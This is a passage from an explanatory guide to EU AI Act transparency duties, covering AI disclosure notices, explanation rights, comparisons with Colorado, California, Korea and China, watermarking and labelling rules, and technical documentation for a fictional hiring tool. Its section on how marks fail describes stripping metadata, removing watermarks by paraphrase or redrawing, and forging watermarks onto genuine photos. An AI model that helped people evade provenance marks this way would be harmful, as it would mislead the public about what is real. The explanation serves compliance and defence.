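Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people about two kinds of system that they may not realise are being used on them. Emotion recognition systems infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of a face. Biometric categorisation systems use such data to assign people to groups, for example by age.

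The deployer must tell everyone exposed to the system, including children, that it is operating. A museum that estimates visitors' ages from camera images could put a sign at each entrance to the room, and a game that analyses players' faces could show a message before it starts. The duty also applies if the museum analyses the recordings a week later. The AI Act does not require the sign to give the reason for the analysis, but data protection law may, so it makes sense to combine the two notices.

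The Act prohibits most emotion recognition in workplaces and education, so a shop could not score its cashiers' smiles even if it put up a sign disclosing the practice.

Article 26(11) deals with the ranked applicant. A deployer that uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform those people that it is using the system. The Irish supermarket chain will therefore have to tell everyone whom Shortlist ranks, not only those it rejects. This duty starts with the other high-risk duties for hiring tools on 2 December 2027. The chain could add two sentences to its application form:

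> We use an AI system called Shortlist to score applications. Our recruiters use the scores when they decide whom to interview.

The second sentence has to match what the recruiters do. If they never open an application that scores below 60, the form should state this.

### Explaining a decision

A rejected applicant may also want to know why. Her right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already give her one. The date this right takes effect is debatable, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems but is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, whose duties the July amendment postponed. A cautious deployer will prepare now to answer requests.

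The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. This right mainly covers decisions that are made without real human judgement and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. The right may therefore apply when an employer rejects every applicant who scores below 60, even if a recruiter sends the rejection emails.

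In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what the information must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

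A counterfactual explanation shows how different data would have changed the result, but it can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and is refused a loan. The bank tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She gets a pay rise, saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34.

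Saving more than $14,000 could count against her, and the advice may no longer hold now that she is older and earns more, though she has assumed otherwise. Let f(x) be the model's score for an applicant with data x, and let t be the score needed for a loan. From the advice, she knows only that f(x) is at least t for one exact set of values. Her plan is safe only if f(x) stays at or above t throughout a range of ages, incomes and balances around those values. A complex model may approve her at 32 with $14,000 and refuse her at 34 with $15,000.

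An explanation card gives that range in plain language. In one example, based on German credit data, an applicant with no savings learns that saving 100 Deutschmarks would get her the loan, but only if she does not open a checking account, which she might have done without the card. She also learns that her housing makes no difference, and that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result.

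The proposal makes the bank responsible for finding out when its advice fails, which is sensible because the applicant cannot. But the loan example uses a decision tree, whose ranges are easy to find, and Günther and colleagues designed the cards for data in tables, whereas Shortlist uses a language model to read free text. Hiring is also more difficult because, if the supermarket interviews the ten highest-ranked applicants, the score needed depends on who else applies. Even if a forklift licence would have put an applicant in the top ten for this vacancy, it may not for the next one.

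### Colorado, California and South Korea

Colorado will soon require more than the EU does when AI contributes to a decision against someone. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI, which had not yet taken effect, with one covering technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), deployers must give notice where people encounter the tool and describe its role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. People can also correct wrong data and request human review.

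An applicant in the EU has to ask for an explanation, but a Colorado employer must send the description without being asked. If a Colorado employer used an AI tool to pick 10 interviewees from 87 applicants, it would have to send a description to each of the 77 it didn't pick.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require these descriptions to give the principal reasons, any score on which the outcome was based, and any inferences together with the data behind them. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough as a reason, but "internal standards" would be too vague. A deployer that could not explain how the tool influenced the decision would be in breach. Employers would therefore need to check that a tool such as Shortlist can give reasons for individual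 scores before they buy it.

The department revised the draft in October, and some of this may change. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect on 1 January 2027, and asked for a delay of at least twelve months, a grace period or staged dates. The complaint is reasonable, since the department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", which it did not define. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay the law. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date in late November, and the same date for California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

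Colorado's separate chatbot law also starts on that day. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a duty to tell users that they are interacting with AI.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that provide something like a social relationship, not to ordinary customer service. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the operator must give notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The EU requires notice unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. If most users would suspect AI but could not be sure, the EU therefore requires a notice, but California may not. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that SB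 243 does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests disclosing anyway because users may sue.

California's rules are more specific than the EU's for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must always tell these users that they are dealing with AI. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours during a continuing chat to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

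South Korea's AI Basic Act is more flexible about where the notice goes. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that advance notice that a product uses generative AI can appear in the terms of use, on screen or at the place where the business provides the service. The EU would not accept notice in the terms of use alone. But Korea also requires businesses to label AI output, and for a chatbot the official guidelines suggest an initial notice or a permanent logo in the chat window. Korean users will therefore often see much the same notices as European users.

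Korea and the EU differ over video games. Korea's guidelines ask game companies to identify AI characters, by name or in their opening dialogue, whereas the European Commission considers it obvious in some single-player games that the characters are AI. Korea's penalties are also much lower. The law firm BKL, writing when Korea's detailed rules were still in draft, put the maximum fine for a missing notice at 30 million won, roughly €20,000, with a grace period before fines begin. The EU's maximum for large companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

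## Marking and labelling AI-generated content

Suppose an Irish supermarket chain publishes a recruitment video in which a fictional shelf-stacker, created with a video generator, describes her first week. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the generator's provider to put a mark (a signal that software can read) in the video. Article 50(4) requires the chain, as the deployer, to add a label (a notice that people can see or hear).

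Under the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, a label must be clear to viewers without any technical tool, so deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark to label content. Providers must mark most of the images, audio, video and text their systems generate, however harmless, while deployers must label only deepfakes and certain published text.

### What providers must mark

Article 50(2) covers content that AI generates and existing content that AI alters substantially, including work that is partly human. The Commission's examples put the boundary roughly here:

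| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Rewriting text so that its style or meaning changes |
| Translating or transcribing | Summarising |
| Removing dust spots, blurring faces | Adding or removing a person so that the picture's meaning changes |
| Source code, including its comments | Text written for people to read |
| Single words, short captions, short strings of numbers | Longer passages |
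| Messages that only machines process | An AI agent's email to a person |
| Intermediate steps in making a film or game | The finished film or game |

The first three rows are based on exceptions in the Act itself, for standard editing and for changes that do not substantially alter the input. The Act also makes an exception for crime investigation, as it does for chatbot notices. The exclusion of source code is less secure because it is based on the Commission's view of the duty's purpose. A court could disagree, though few people have a reason to bring a case about it.

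Some industrial and business systems are also exempt, provided that their output is strictly technical, only a defined group of professionals at the provider and the deployer may see it, and safeguards prevent it from spreading further.

A score of 72 from Shortlist, Brackenfold's ranking tool, needs no mark. If Shortlist also writes a paragraph summarising each CV, that paragraph probably does need one, because summaries are on the Commission's list and a description of a job applicant is hardly technical. The postponement of the high-risk duties doesn't change this, so a firm that treats all the duties for its hiring tool as starting in December 2027 could already be in breach.

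### How marks work and how they fail

**Signed metadata** is information stored in a file alongside the content. For an image, the generator writes a statement that AI made it and computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the image. It then signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether the image has changed since.

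The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. IPTC (2026), which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the EU code's description of signed metadata, although the code does not name it.

Signed metadata is hard to forge, but it can easily be lost. A screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and many apps discard metadata when they compress an upload. The signature also proves only who signed the metadata. Someone can display an AI image on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures, and the new image will carry a valid record that a camera took it.

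**Imperceptible watermarks** are embedded in the content itself. For an image, the system makes small changes across the pixels that people do not notice but a detector can find, so the watermark can survive a screenshot. The best-known example is Google's SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on interoperable watermarking based on SynthID.

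Text has no pixels to adjust, so the system has to influence the choice of words. In the method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens before each choice, and the model leans towards the favoured ones. A detector with the key counts them. If half the vocabulary is favoured each time, the score for a text of T tokens, of which g are favoured, is:

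z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

Suppose the watermarked model picks a favoured token 65% of the time, while a human writer does so 50% of the time by chance. A watermarked text of 200 tokens has about 130 favoured ones and scores 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 human texts of that length would score as high. A watermarked text of 40 tokens has about 26 favoured ones and scores 1.9, and about one in 25 human texts of that length would score as high. Detection therefore requires a reasonably long text. The text must also be one that could have been worded differently, since a model listing opening hours has few words to choose between.

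Paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, can remove its watermark. For images, an attacker can add noise and have another model redraw the picture. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that this removes several kinds of invisible watermark with little visible change to the picture, and other researchers have since published further attacks. Removal may still be detectable, and *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examines whether it leaves forensic traces.

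An attacker can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph, so that a detector identifies it as AI-generated. A politician photographed taking a bribe could do this to discredit the picture.

**Fingerprinting and logging** store a record of the content without changing it. A fingerprint is a condensed description of an image or sound that stays nearly the same when the file is resized or compressed. A log is a word-for-word copy, usually of text. The provider checks an item by searching its database for a match.

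An attacker has nothing to strip out of the file, but heavy editing can still prevent a match. Looser matching finds more edited copies but also produces more false matches. Both methods require the provider to maintain a database, and a log of everything people generate is a serious privacy risk.

### What the code of practice requires

In June 2026 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). It is separate from the code for general-purpose models. It has one part for providers and one for deployers, and companies can sign either or both.

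The code uses "will" for measures signatories must take, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the final version separates the two more clearly than the drafts did.

| | Mandatory for signatories | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Two layers for most content; best efforts to preserve existing metadata; terms that prohibit removing it | Fingerprinting, logging, naming the system and its provider in the metadata |
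| Detection | A detector for every marking technique used | Forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in unmarked content |
| Testing | Tests before release and regularly afterwards | Outside experts who try to defeat the marks |
| Labelling | A clear label, with the letters "AI" where it is visual | The EU's own icon; details of what AI changed |

#### Two layers

No single technique is good enough yet, so images, audio and video need both signed metadata and a watermark. Text also needs both if its file format can carry metadata, as PDF and Word documents can. Text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is sufficient. Text under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark.

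A 60-word answer about parking from Brackenfold's chatbot therefore needs no mark, but a 300-word explanation of the application process needs a watermark. If the chatbot also offers these answers as PDFs, both files need signed metadata, and the longer one still needs a watermark.

Brackenfold did not build the underlying model, so it will probably want to use its supplier's watermark. The code allows this but leaves Brackenfold responsible for the result. Since Brackenfold trained the model further, it should ask whether the watermark still works on the modified version, and test that it does.

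#### A detector that others can use

Signatories must offer a free detector, because a mark is not much use if only the provider can find it. The detector must be open to the general public if they may see the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users can charge people who make very large numbers of requests, if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations always get free access without a volume limit.

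For chat text, providers may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, because its results are less reliable and could mislead. A teacher who suspects that a pupil used AI may therefore be unable to check, unless her school gets access as an educational institution. The restriction is reasonable because a false accusation can harm a pupil.

The provider must delete uploaded content immediately after checking it. If it replaces the detector, the new one must still recognise the old marks.

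#### Testing the four qualities

Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The code turns each quality into something a provider can check:

| Quality | Meaning | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can get a result and understand it | Ask ordinary users what the result means |
| Reliable | The detector identifies the provider's unaltered content correctly | Measure error rates for different lengths, sizes and subjects |
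| Robust | It still works after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks | Crop, compress, paraphrase, print and scan; try to remove or copy the mark |
| Interoperable | Detection works across different providers' systems | Check a file with a tool that another organisation built |

IPTC points out that no current technology has all four qualities. The law allows for this by taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art. But the Commission treats feasibility as an objective question, so a small company cannot call a method infeasible just because it lacks the staff.

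The code also sets no maximum error rate. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at first rely on their own tests.

Those tests can make a detector look more accurate than it is if the samples are small. If a detector wrongly flags none of 300 human-written texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence, when there are no false alarms, is about 3 divided by the number of texts. To show a rate below 0.1%, Brackenfold would need about 3,000 texts with no false alarms.

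Interoperability matters because a fact-checker who finds a suspicious picture does not know which system made it, so at present she has to try each provider's detector in turn. If she tries 20 detectors on a genuine photograph, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging it, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can adopt a standard way to send queries to the right detector, add a readable "signpost" to the content that names the detector to use, run a shared detector, or use a comparable solution.

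### What a detector's result means

A detector that looks accurate can still be wrong about much of what it flags. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 pictures, of which 2% are AI-made, and its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 19,000 AI-made pictures and 9,800 others, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
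| AI-made | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Not AI-made | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Only 19,000 of the 28,800 flagged pictures, or 66%, are AI-made. The other third are genuine, because the detector wrongly flags 1% of a very large number of genuine pictures. Cutting this false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the AI-made share to 95%. Catching every AI picture with the false-alarm rate still at 1% would raise it only to 67%. Anyone buying a detector should therefore ask about its false-alarm rate first, and should estimate how much of their own material is AI-made before trusting a flag.

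A negative result is also easy to misread. A provider's detector looks for that provider's marks, so it can miss a picture from another company's system, or one whose marks somebody removed. "This image is not AI-generated" would be a bad message. A better one is:

> We found no mark from our systems in this image. Another AI system may have made it, or someone may have removed the mark.

The code requires positive results to be labelled, where technically feasible, with their basis, whether metadata, a watermark or something else. This is useful because a valid signature is usually stronger evidence than a weak watermark in a short text.

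### What deployers must label

#### Deepfakes

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. Content showing Aoife, an invented employee in a realistic shop, is therefore a deepfake even though she does not exist. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not, because the scene could not plausibly exist.

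This reading stretches the word "existing", and a court might reject it. But it fits the purpose of the rule, since an invented colleague could mislead applicants as easily as a copy of a real one. The chain should therefore label the video.

Whether content needs a label depends on how it would appear to the people likely to see it, including children and others whom it could mislead more easily, and not on the deployer's intentions. An advertisement can show a real car in front of an AI-generated mountain without a label, as long as the picture does not mislead buyers about the car. If AI makes the product look better than it is, the advertisement needs a label.

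Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional still need a label, but it can go somewhere less intrusive, such as the opening credits or an exhibition leaflet. Advertisers will find it hard to use this rule, since all the advertising examples in the Commission's guidelines require standard labelling (Reed Smith, 2026).

#### Published text

Deployers must also label text that AI has generated or altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This rule covers an AI-written article on the supermarket chain's website that compares diets for people with diabetes. It covers product descriptions only if they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

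No label is needed if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, so a spell-check is not enough. If AI substantially rewrites the text after the editor approves it, the exception no longer applies.

Companies outside the media that sign the code must keep a written policy on review and publish contact details for whoever is responsible. They do not have to record each review, which saves work but leaves an authority with little evidence of whether anyone read a particular article. A company that relies on the exception would be wise to record, for each article, the reviewer's name, the date and the facts checked.

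#### The EU icon

The EU offers three free icons: one for content that AI generated, one for content that AI modified, and a basic "AI" icon to which deployers can add their own text or an interactive layer. According to the code, people in user tests in several member states noticed versions with a word such as "modified" more, and understood them better, than versions without one. Deployers can design their own label instead, if it follows the same rules.

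People must be able to see the label without clicking, from the moment they see the content. A video needs the label at the beginning, again after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and where possible at regular intervals, because people join late and share clips. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the start. For text, the label can go near the headline.

A good label for the Aoife video would show the "AI generated" icon in the top right corner throughout. A line in the closing credits reading "Made with innovative digital tools" would be a bad label. The chain could also add "Aoife is not a real employee". The law does not require this, but it is probably what an applicant most wants to know.

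### Whether marks and labels reach people

Most people see AI-generated content on platforms that did not create or commission it. The EU AI Act does not treat a platform as a deployer if it only distributes other people's content, so the Commission can only encourage such platforms to preserve marks and labels. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks such as disinformation, and labelling deepfakes is one measure they can choose.

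In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real. The test shows that content a provider has marked correctly can still reach viewers with no indication that it is AI-generated. It used one video and predates the EU duty, so it does not show how platforms behave now.

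Labels can make readers doubt true content as well as false. Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole piece without human supervision.

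The code states that labels describe the origin of content, not its trustworthiness, but readers evidently draw conclusions about both. This is a problem for a public body that uses AI to write accurate storm warnings, because readers may trust the labelled warnings less. More specific wording might help. If AI only shortened a warning that a meteorologist wrote, the label "Summarised by AI from the forecaster's report" gives readers less reason to assume that nobody checked the warning.

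### China and California

China and California both put duties on platforms, which the EU's marking rules do not.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | All sizes | Services offered to the public in China | Generative systems with more than 1 million monthly users |
| Text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden mark | Must have the four qualities | Metadata, with watermarks encouraged | Must identify the provider, system, time and content |
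| Visible label | Deployers label deepfakes and certain text | Providers label content that could confuse the public | Providers must offer users the option |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must check for marks and add labels | Large platforms must show provenance data from 1 January 2027 |
| Detector for the public | Yes | Not required | Yes, free of charge |

China's labelling measures require platforms to label content at one of three levels of certainty. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform labels it that way. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only signs of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. They can ask a provider for a version without a visible label, but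 the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and must keep a record for at least six months.

The graded labels are more accurate than a yes or no, but the third level depends on the kind of detector that produces many false alarms. On the figures above, a platform would label 9,800 genuine pictures in every million as "suspected".

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, originally applied only to providers and companies that license their systems. AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, delayed the act and extended it to platforms and device makers. From 2027, large platforms must tell users about provenance data that meets established standards, and must not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users record such data in what they capture. Marking genuine photographs as well as AI images could help where AI marks fail, because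 a fake stripped of its AI mark would still lack a camera's signature.

Brackenfold's chatbot falls outside the Californian law because it produces only text and has far fewer than a million users. A company that makes images for all three markets could use C2PA metadata and a watermark as a common base, then add China's required fields and visible labels for content it offers there.

### The argument over the code

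Google signed the code in July 2026, but Massin, who heads the company's government affairs work with the EU institutions, warned that flooding online content with overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures would make it harder for people to get clear context. She also argued against adding regulatory complexity while the technology is still developing. Earlier, Google had objected that many provisions in the code's second draft lacked a clear legal basis in the Act.

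Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, took the opposite view in the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), saying that Europeans have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read, especially when it can shape public debate. On the legal objection, the Commission's question-and-answer document *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* states that the code adds no obligations to those in the AI Act. The Commission also argues that common practices are better than each company taking a different approach.

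Massin's concern applies much more to visible labels than to marks, which people see only if they look for them. The Act requires labels only on deepfakes and certain text, but companies may label more than they have to, because adding an icon is cheaper than paying a lawyer to decide whether a picture is a deepfake. The Commission's broad reading of "existing" makes this more likely. A company can reduce unnecessary labels by deciding once whether to label each type of content, such as product pictures or staff videos, and recording why.

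About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed as providers. Midjourney and xAI, which both offer image generators, had not.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July. Authorities will therefore mainly check whether signatories follow it, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign must justify their own methods, and the Commission expects them to compare these with the code's measures. For Brackenfold, that comparison could take nearly as much work as following the code, so signing the providers' part makes sense once its supplier has shown that the watermark works.

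## Writing the technical documentation for a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system must write its technical documentation before selling the system, and keep the documentation up to date. For hiring tools, this duty starts on 2 December 2027. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough clear information to check this.

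Even if the exemption for older systems covers the current version of Shortlist, Brackenfold should start on the file now, while the people who made the design choices still work there.

### The nine headings

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents under nine headings, each to the extent that it applies to the system. For Shortlist, they could look like this:

| Heading | Evidence | Who holds it |
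|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version and its relation to earlier ones, connected software, screenshots, instructions for customers | Product manager |
| 2. Elements and development | Design choices and reasons, architecture, computing resources, data, oversight measures, security, signed test reports | Engineers, data team, model supplier |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, what a CV must contain for the tool to read it | Head of testing, customer support |
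| 4. Performance metrics | Why these metrics suit a hiring tool | Head of testing |
| 5. Risk management | Each risk, the measure against it, and who accepted what remains | Compliance manager |
| 6. Changes | What changed in each release, and why | Release manager |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of other solutions | Compliance manager |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the provider's signed statement that the system complies | The director who signs it |
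| 9. Monitoring after sale | The plan for collecting and reviewing customers' experience | Customer support, product manager |

Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* notes that the documentation helps determine a system's intended purpose, so the purpose stated under heading 1 should match what the sales team promises.

Heading 2, the longest, covers what the system optimises for and the assumptions behind the main design choices, including assumptions about the people it will assess. If Brackenfold trained Shortlist on old CVs and recruiters' decisions, the tool learned to prefer people like those recruiters chose before, and Brackenfold has to state this in the file. For training data, the annex calls for datasheets, the format that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describing where the data came from and how the team selected, labelled and cleaned it.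 Test reports need a date and the signature of whoever is responsible.

Heading 4, on the choice of metric, is easy to skip because it needs only a few sentences, but the choice can matter more than the score. For example, if 5% of applicants for a vacancy were suitable, a tool that rejected everyone would be 95% accurate.

The Commission has to publish guidance and a voluntary template for heading 9 by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start. Brackenfold should draft its plan before then and adjust it to the guidance once it is published. The declaration under heading 8 comes last, since nobody should sign it until the rest is finished.

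### A worked entry on bias

Here is a bad entry:

> Shortlist was tested for bias before release.

An inspector cannot tell from this sentence which version of the tool Brackenfold tested, on whom, or what the results were, including whether the tool failed.

Suppose Brackenfold runs version 3.2 on 900 past applications, 400 from women and 500 from men. Shortlist selects 120 of the women (30%) and 200 of the men (40%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, and the gap is 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap is:

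0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 500) = 0.10 ± 0.062

The gap could therefore plausibly be from about 4 to 16 points, and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With a tenth as many applications and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −10 to 30 points, too wide to show whether there is a gap at all. The entry therefore has to give the counts as well as the percentages.

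The ratio is also uncertain, with an interval of about 0.62 to 0.90. US enforcement agencies have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination in hiring, but this test cannot show whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. EU law sets no such threshold.

A useful entry would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Shortlist 3.2, running on the supplier's model of 1 September 2026 |
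| Test | On 9 November 2026 we scored 900 past applications for warehouse jobs at two Irish customers. |
| Result | Shortlist selected 120 of 400 women (30%) and 200 of 500 men (40%). The ratio is 0.75. The gap is 10 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 16). |
| Limits | We tested one type of job at two employers. We did not test for age, ethnicity or disability. Selection rates do not show whether the tool chose the best-qualified people. |
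| Probable cause | When we removed employment dates from the same CVs, the gap fell to 3 points. Career breaks appear to lower scores. |
| Action | We did not release version 3.2. Version 3.3 removes employment dates before scoring. |
| Retest | On 30 November 2026 we scored 900 different applications with version 3.3. It selected 138 of 400 women (34.5%) and 182 of 500 men (36.4%). The gap is 1.9 points (95% interval about −4 to 8). |
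| Remaining risk | A gap of up to 8 points is still possible. We ask customers to compare selection rates every three months. |
| Responsible | Name, signature, date |

The retest does not prove that the gap has gone, because a test of this size can't distinguish no gap from one of 8 points. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take roughly 9,000 applications. Brackenfold might reasonably release version 3.3 anyway, if it records the doubt and follows it up.

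Brackenfold kept the test to one type of job because pooling several can mislead. The same totals could have come from a tool that treated women no worse than men:

| Jobs | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 45 of 100 (45%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Shop | 75 of 300 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All | 120 of 400 (30%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Here the overall gap exists because most women applied for shop jobs, where the tool selected fewer people. Pooling can also hide a real gap, so the results are worth breaking down even when the totals look fine.

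The test report goes under heading 2, the results for each group under heading 3, the reason for using selection rates under heading 4, the remaining risk under heading 5, and the change to version 3.3 under heading 6. Brackenfold should write the entry once and refer to it from the other headings, because five separate copies would soon become inconsistent.

Testing for ethnicity or disability bias is harder because data protection law restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, lets providers use it to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, delete it when the work is finished, and record why they needed it. They must also keep it from other parties. If the Irish supermarket chain holds its applicants' ethnicity data, it may therefore have to run the comparison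 itself and send Brackenfold only the totals. The amendment allows deployers to do this but does not require it.

### Facts the model supplier will not give

Brackenfold knows how it trained its supplier's model further, but not what the supplier originally trained it on. Heading 2 covers both stages of training, where relevant. The written agreement between the two companies should cover the information Brackenfold lacks, and since the July amendment, failing to make such an agreement when required can lead to a fine. But the amendment leaves the companies to decide what information is "necessary", and a firm of 90 people has little leverage over a large developer, though it has the most before it signs or renews the contract.

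The worst way to fill the gap is to copy a phrase such as "trained on diverse, high-quality data" from the supplier's website. A better entry is:

> We asked our supplier on 2 November 2026 whether its training data included CVs, and on 20 November it declined to say. We therefore cannot trace any bias to that data. We test every version of the model before we use it.

This is honest but might not be enough. If an authority decides that Brackenfold cannot show compliance without the missing fact, Brackenfold will have to find other evidence or another supplier. The documents that model developers must provide anyway contain some of the same information.

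### Event logs

Logs are records that the system makes automatically as it runs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record, over their whole lifetime, events that help identify risks and substantial modifications or help the provider and deployer monitor the system.

The article gives a detailed minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that looks for wanted people in a crowd. The list includes the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. Some compliance guides mistakenly apply it to every high-risk system.

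Brackenfold has to decide for itself what Shortlist should log. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* suggests inputs, outputs, timestamps and user changes, along with rules on who can see the logs. For each application, Shortlist could record the time, the vacancy, a reference number for the CV, the versions of the tool and the model, the score, the cut-off and any error. A reference number is safer than a second copy of the CV, but it is useful only while the original exists.

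This would still miss the recruiter who opens only the first ten names. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. If Shortlist also logged which applications recruiters opened and which scores they overruled, the supermarket chain could see that its staff had opened only 10 of 320 shortlisted applications. This is probably the most informative data a hiring tool can record, but the paper's argument goes further than the wording of Article 12. Such a log also monitors the recruiters, so the chain would first have to consider employment and data protection law.

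### Instructions for deployers

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is a lot to ask of one document. They must cover:

- who the provider is and what the system is for
- its accuracy, robustness and security, and what could reduce them
- risks from normal use and from foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups and what input it needs
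- how to interpret the output and oversee the system
- changes the provider has already planned
- the hardware it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance
- where relevant, how to collect, store and read the logs

The recruiter who reads the ranking doesn't need the architecture diagram. She needs to know when to distrust a score. "Shortlist is highly accurate, but users should exercise judgement" gives her nothing to act on. This is better:

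> Shortlist reads CVs in English only. It scores scanned CVs unreliably, so read these yourself. In our November 2026 test for warehouse jobs, it selected 34.5% of women and 36.4% of men. We have not tested it for management jobs, so you should not use it for them. Every three months, compare the selection rates for women and men, and contact us if they differ by more than 5 percentage points.

Each sentence must be supported by the technical documentation. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends engineering practices for collecting this information in a structured way during development, which is easier than getting it from the engineers just before release.

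### Registration in the EU database

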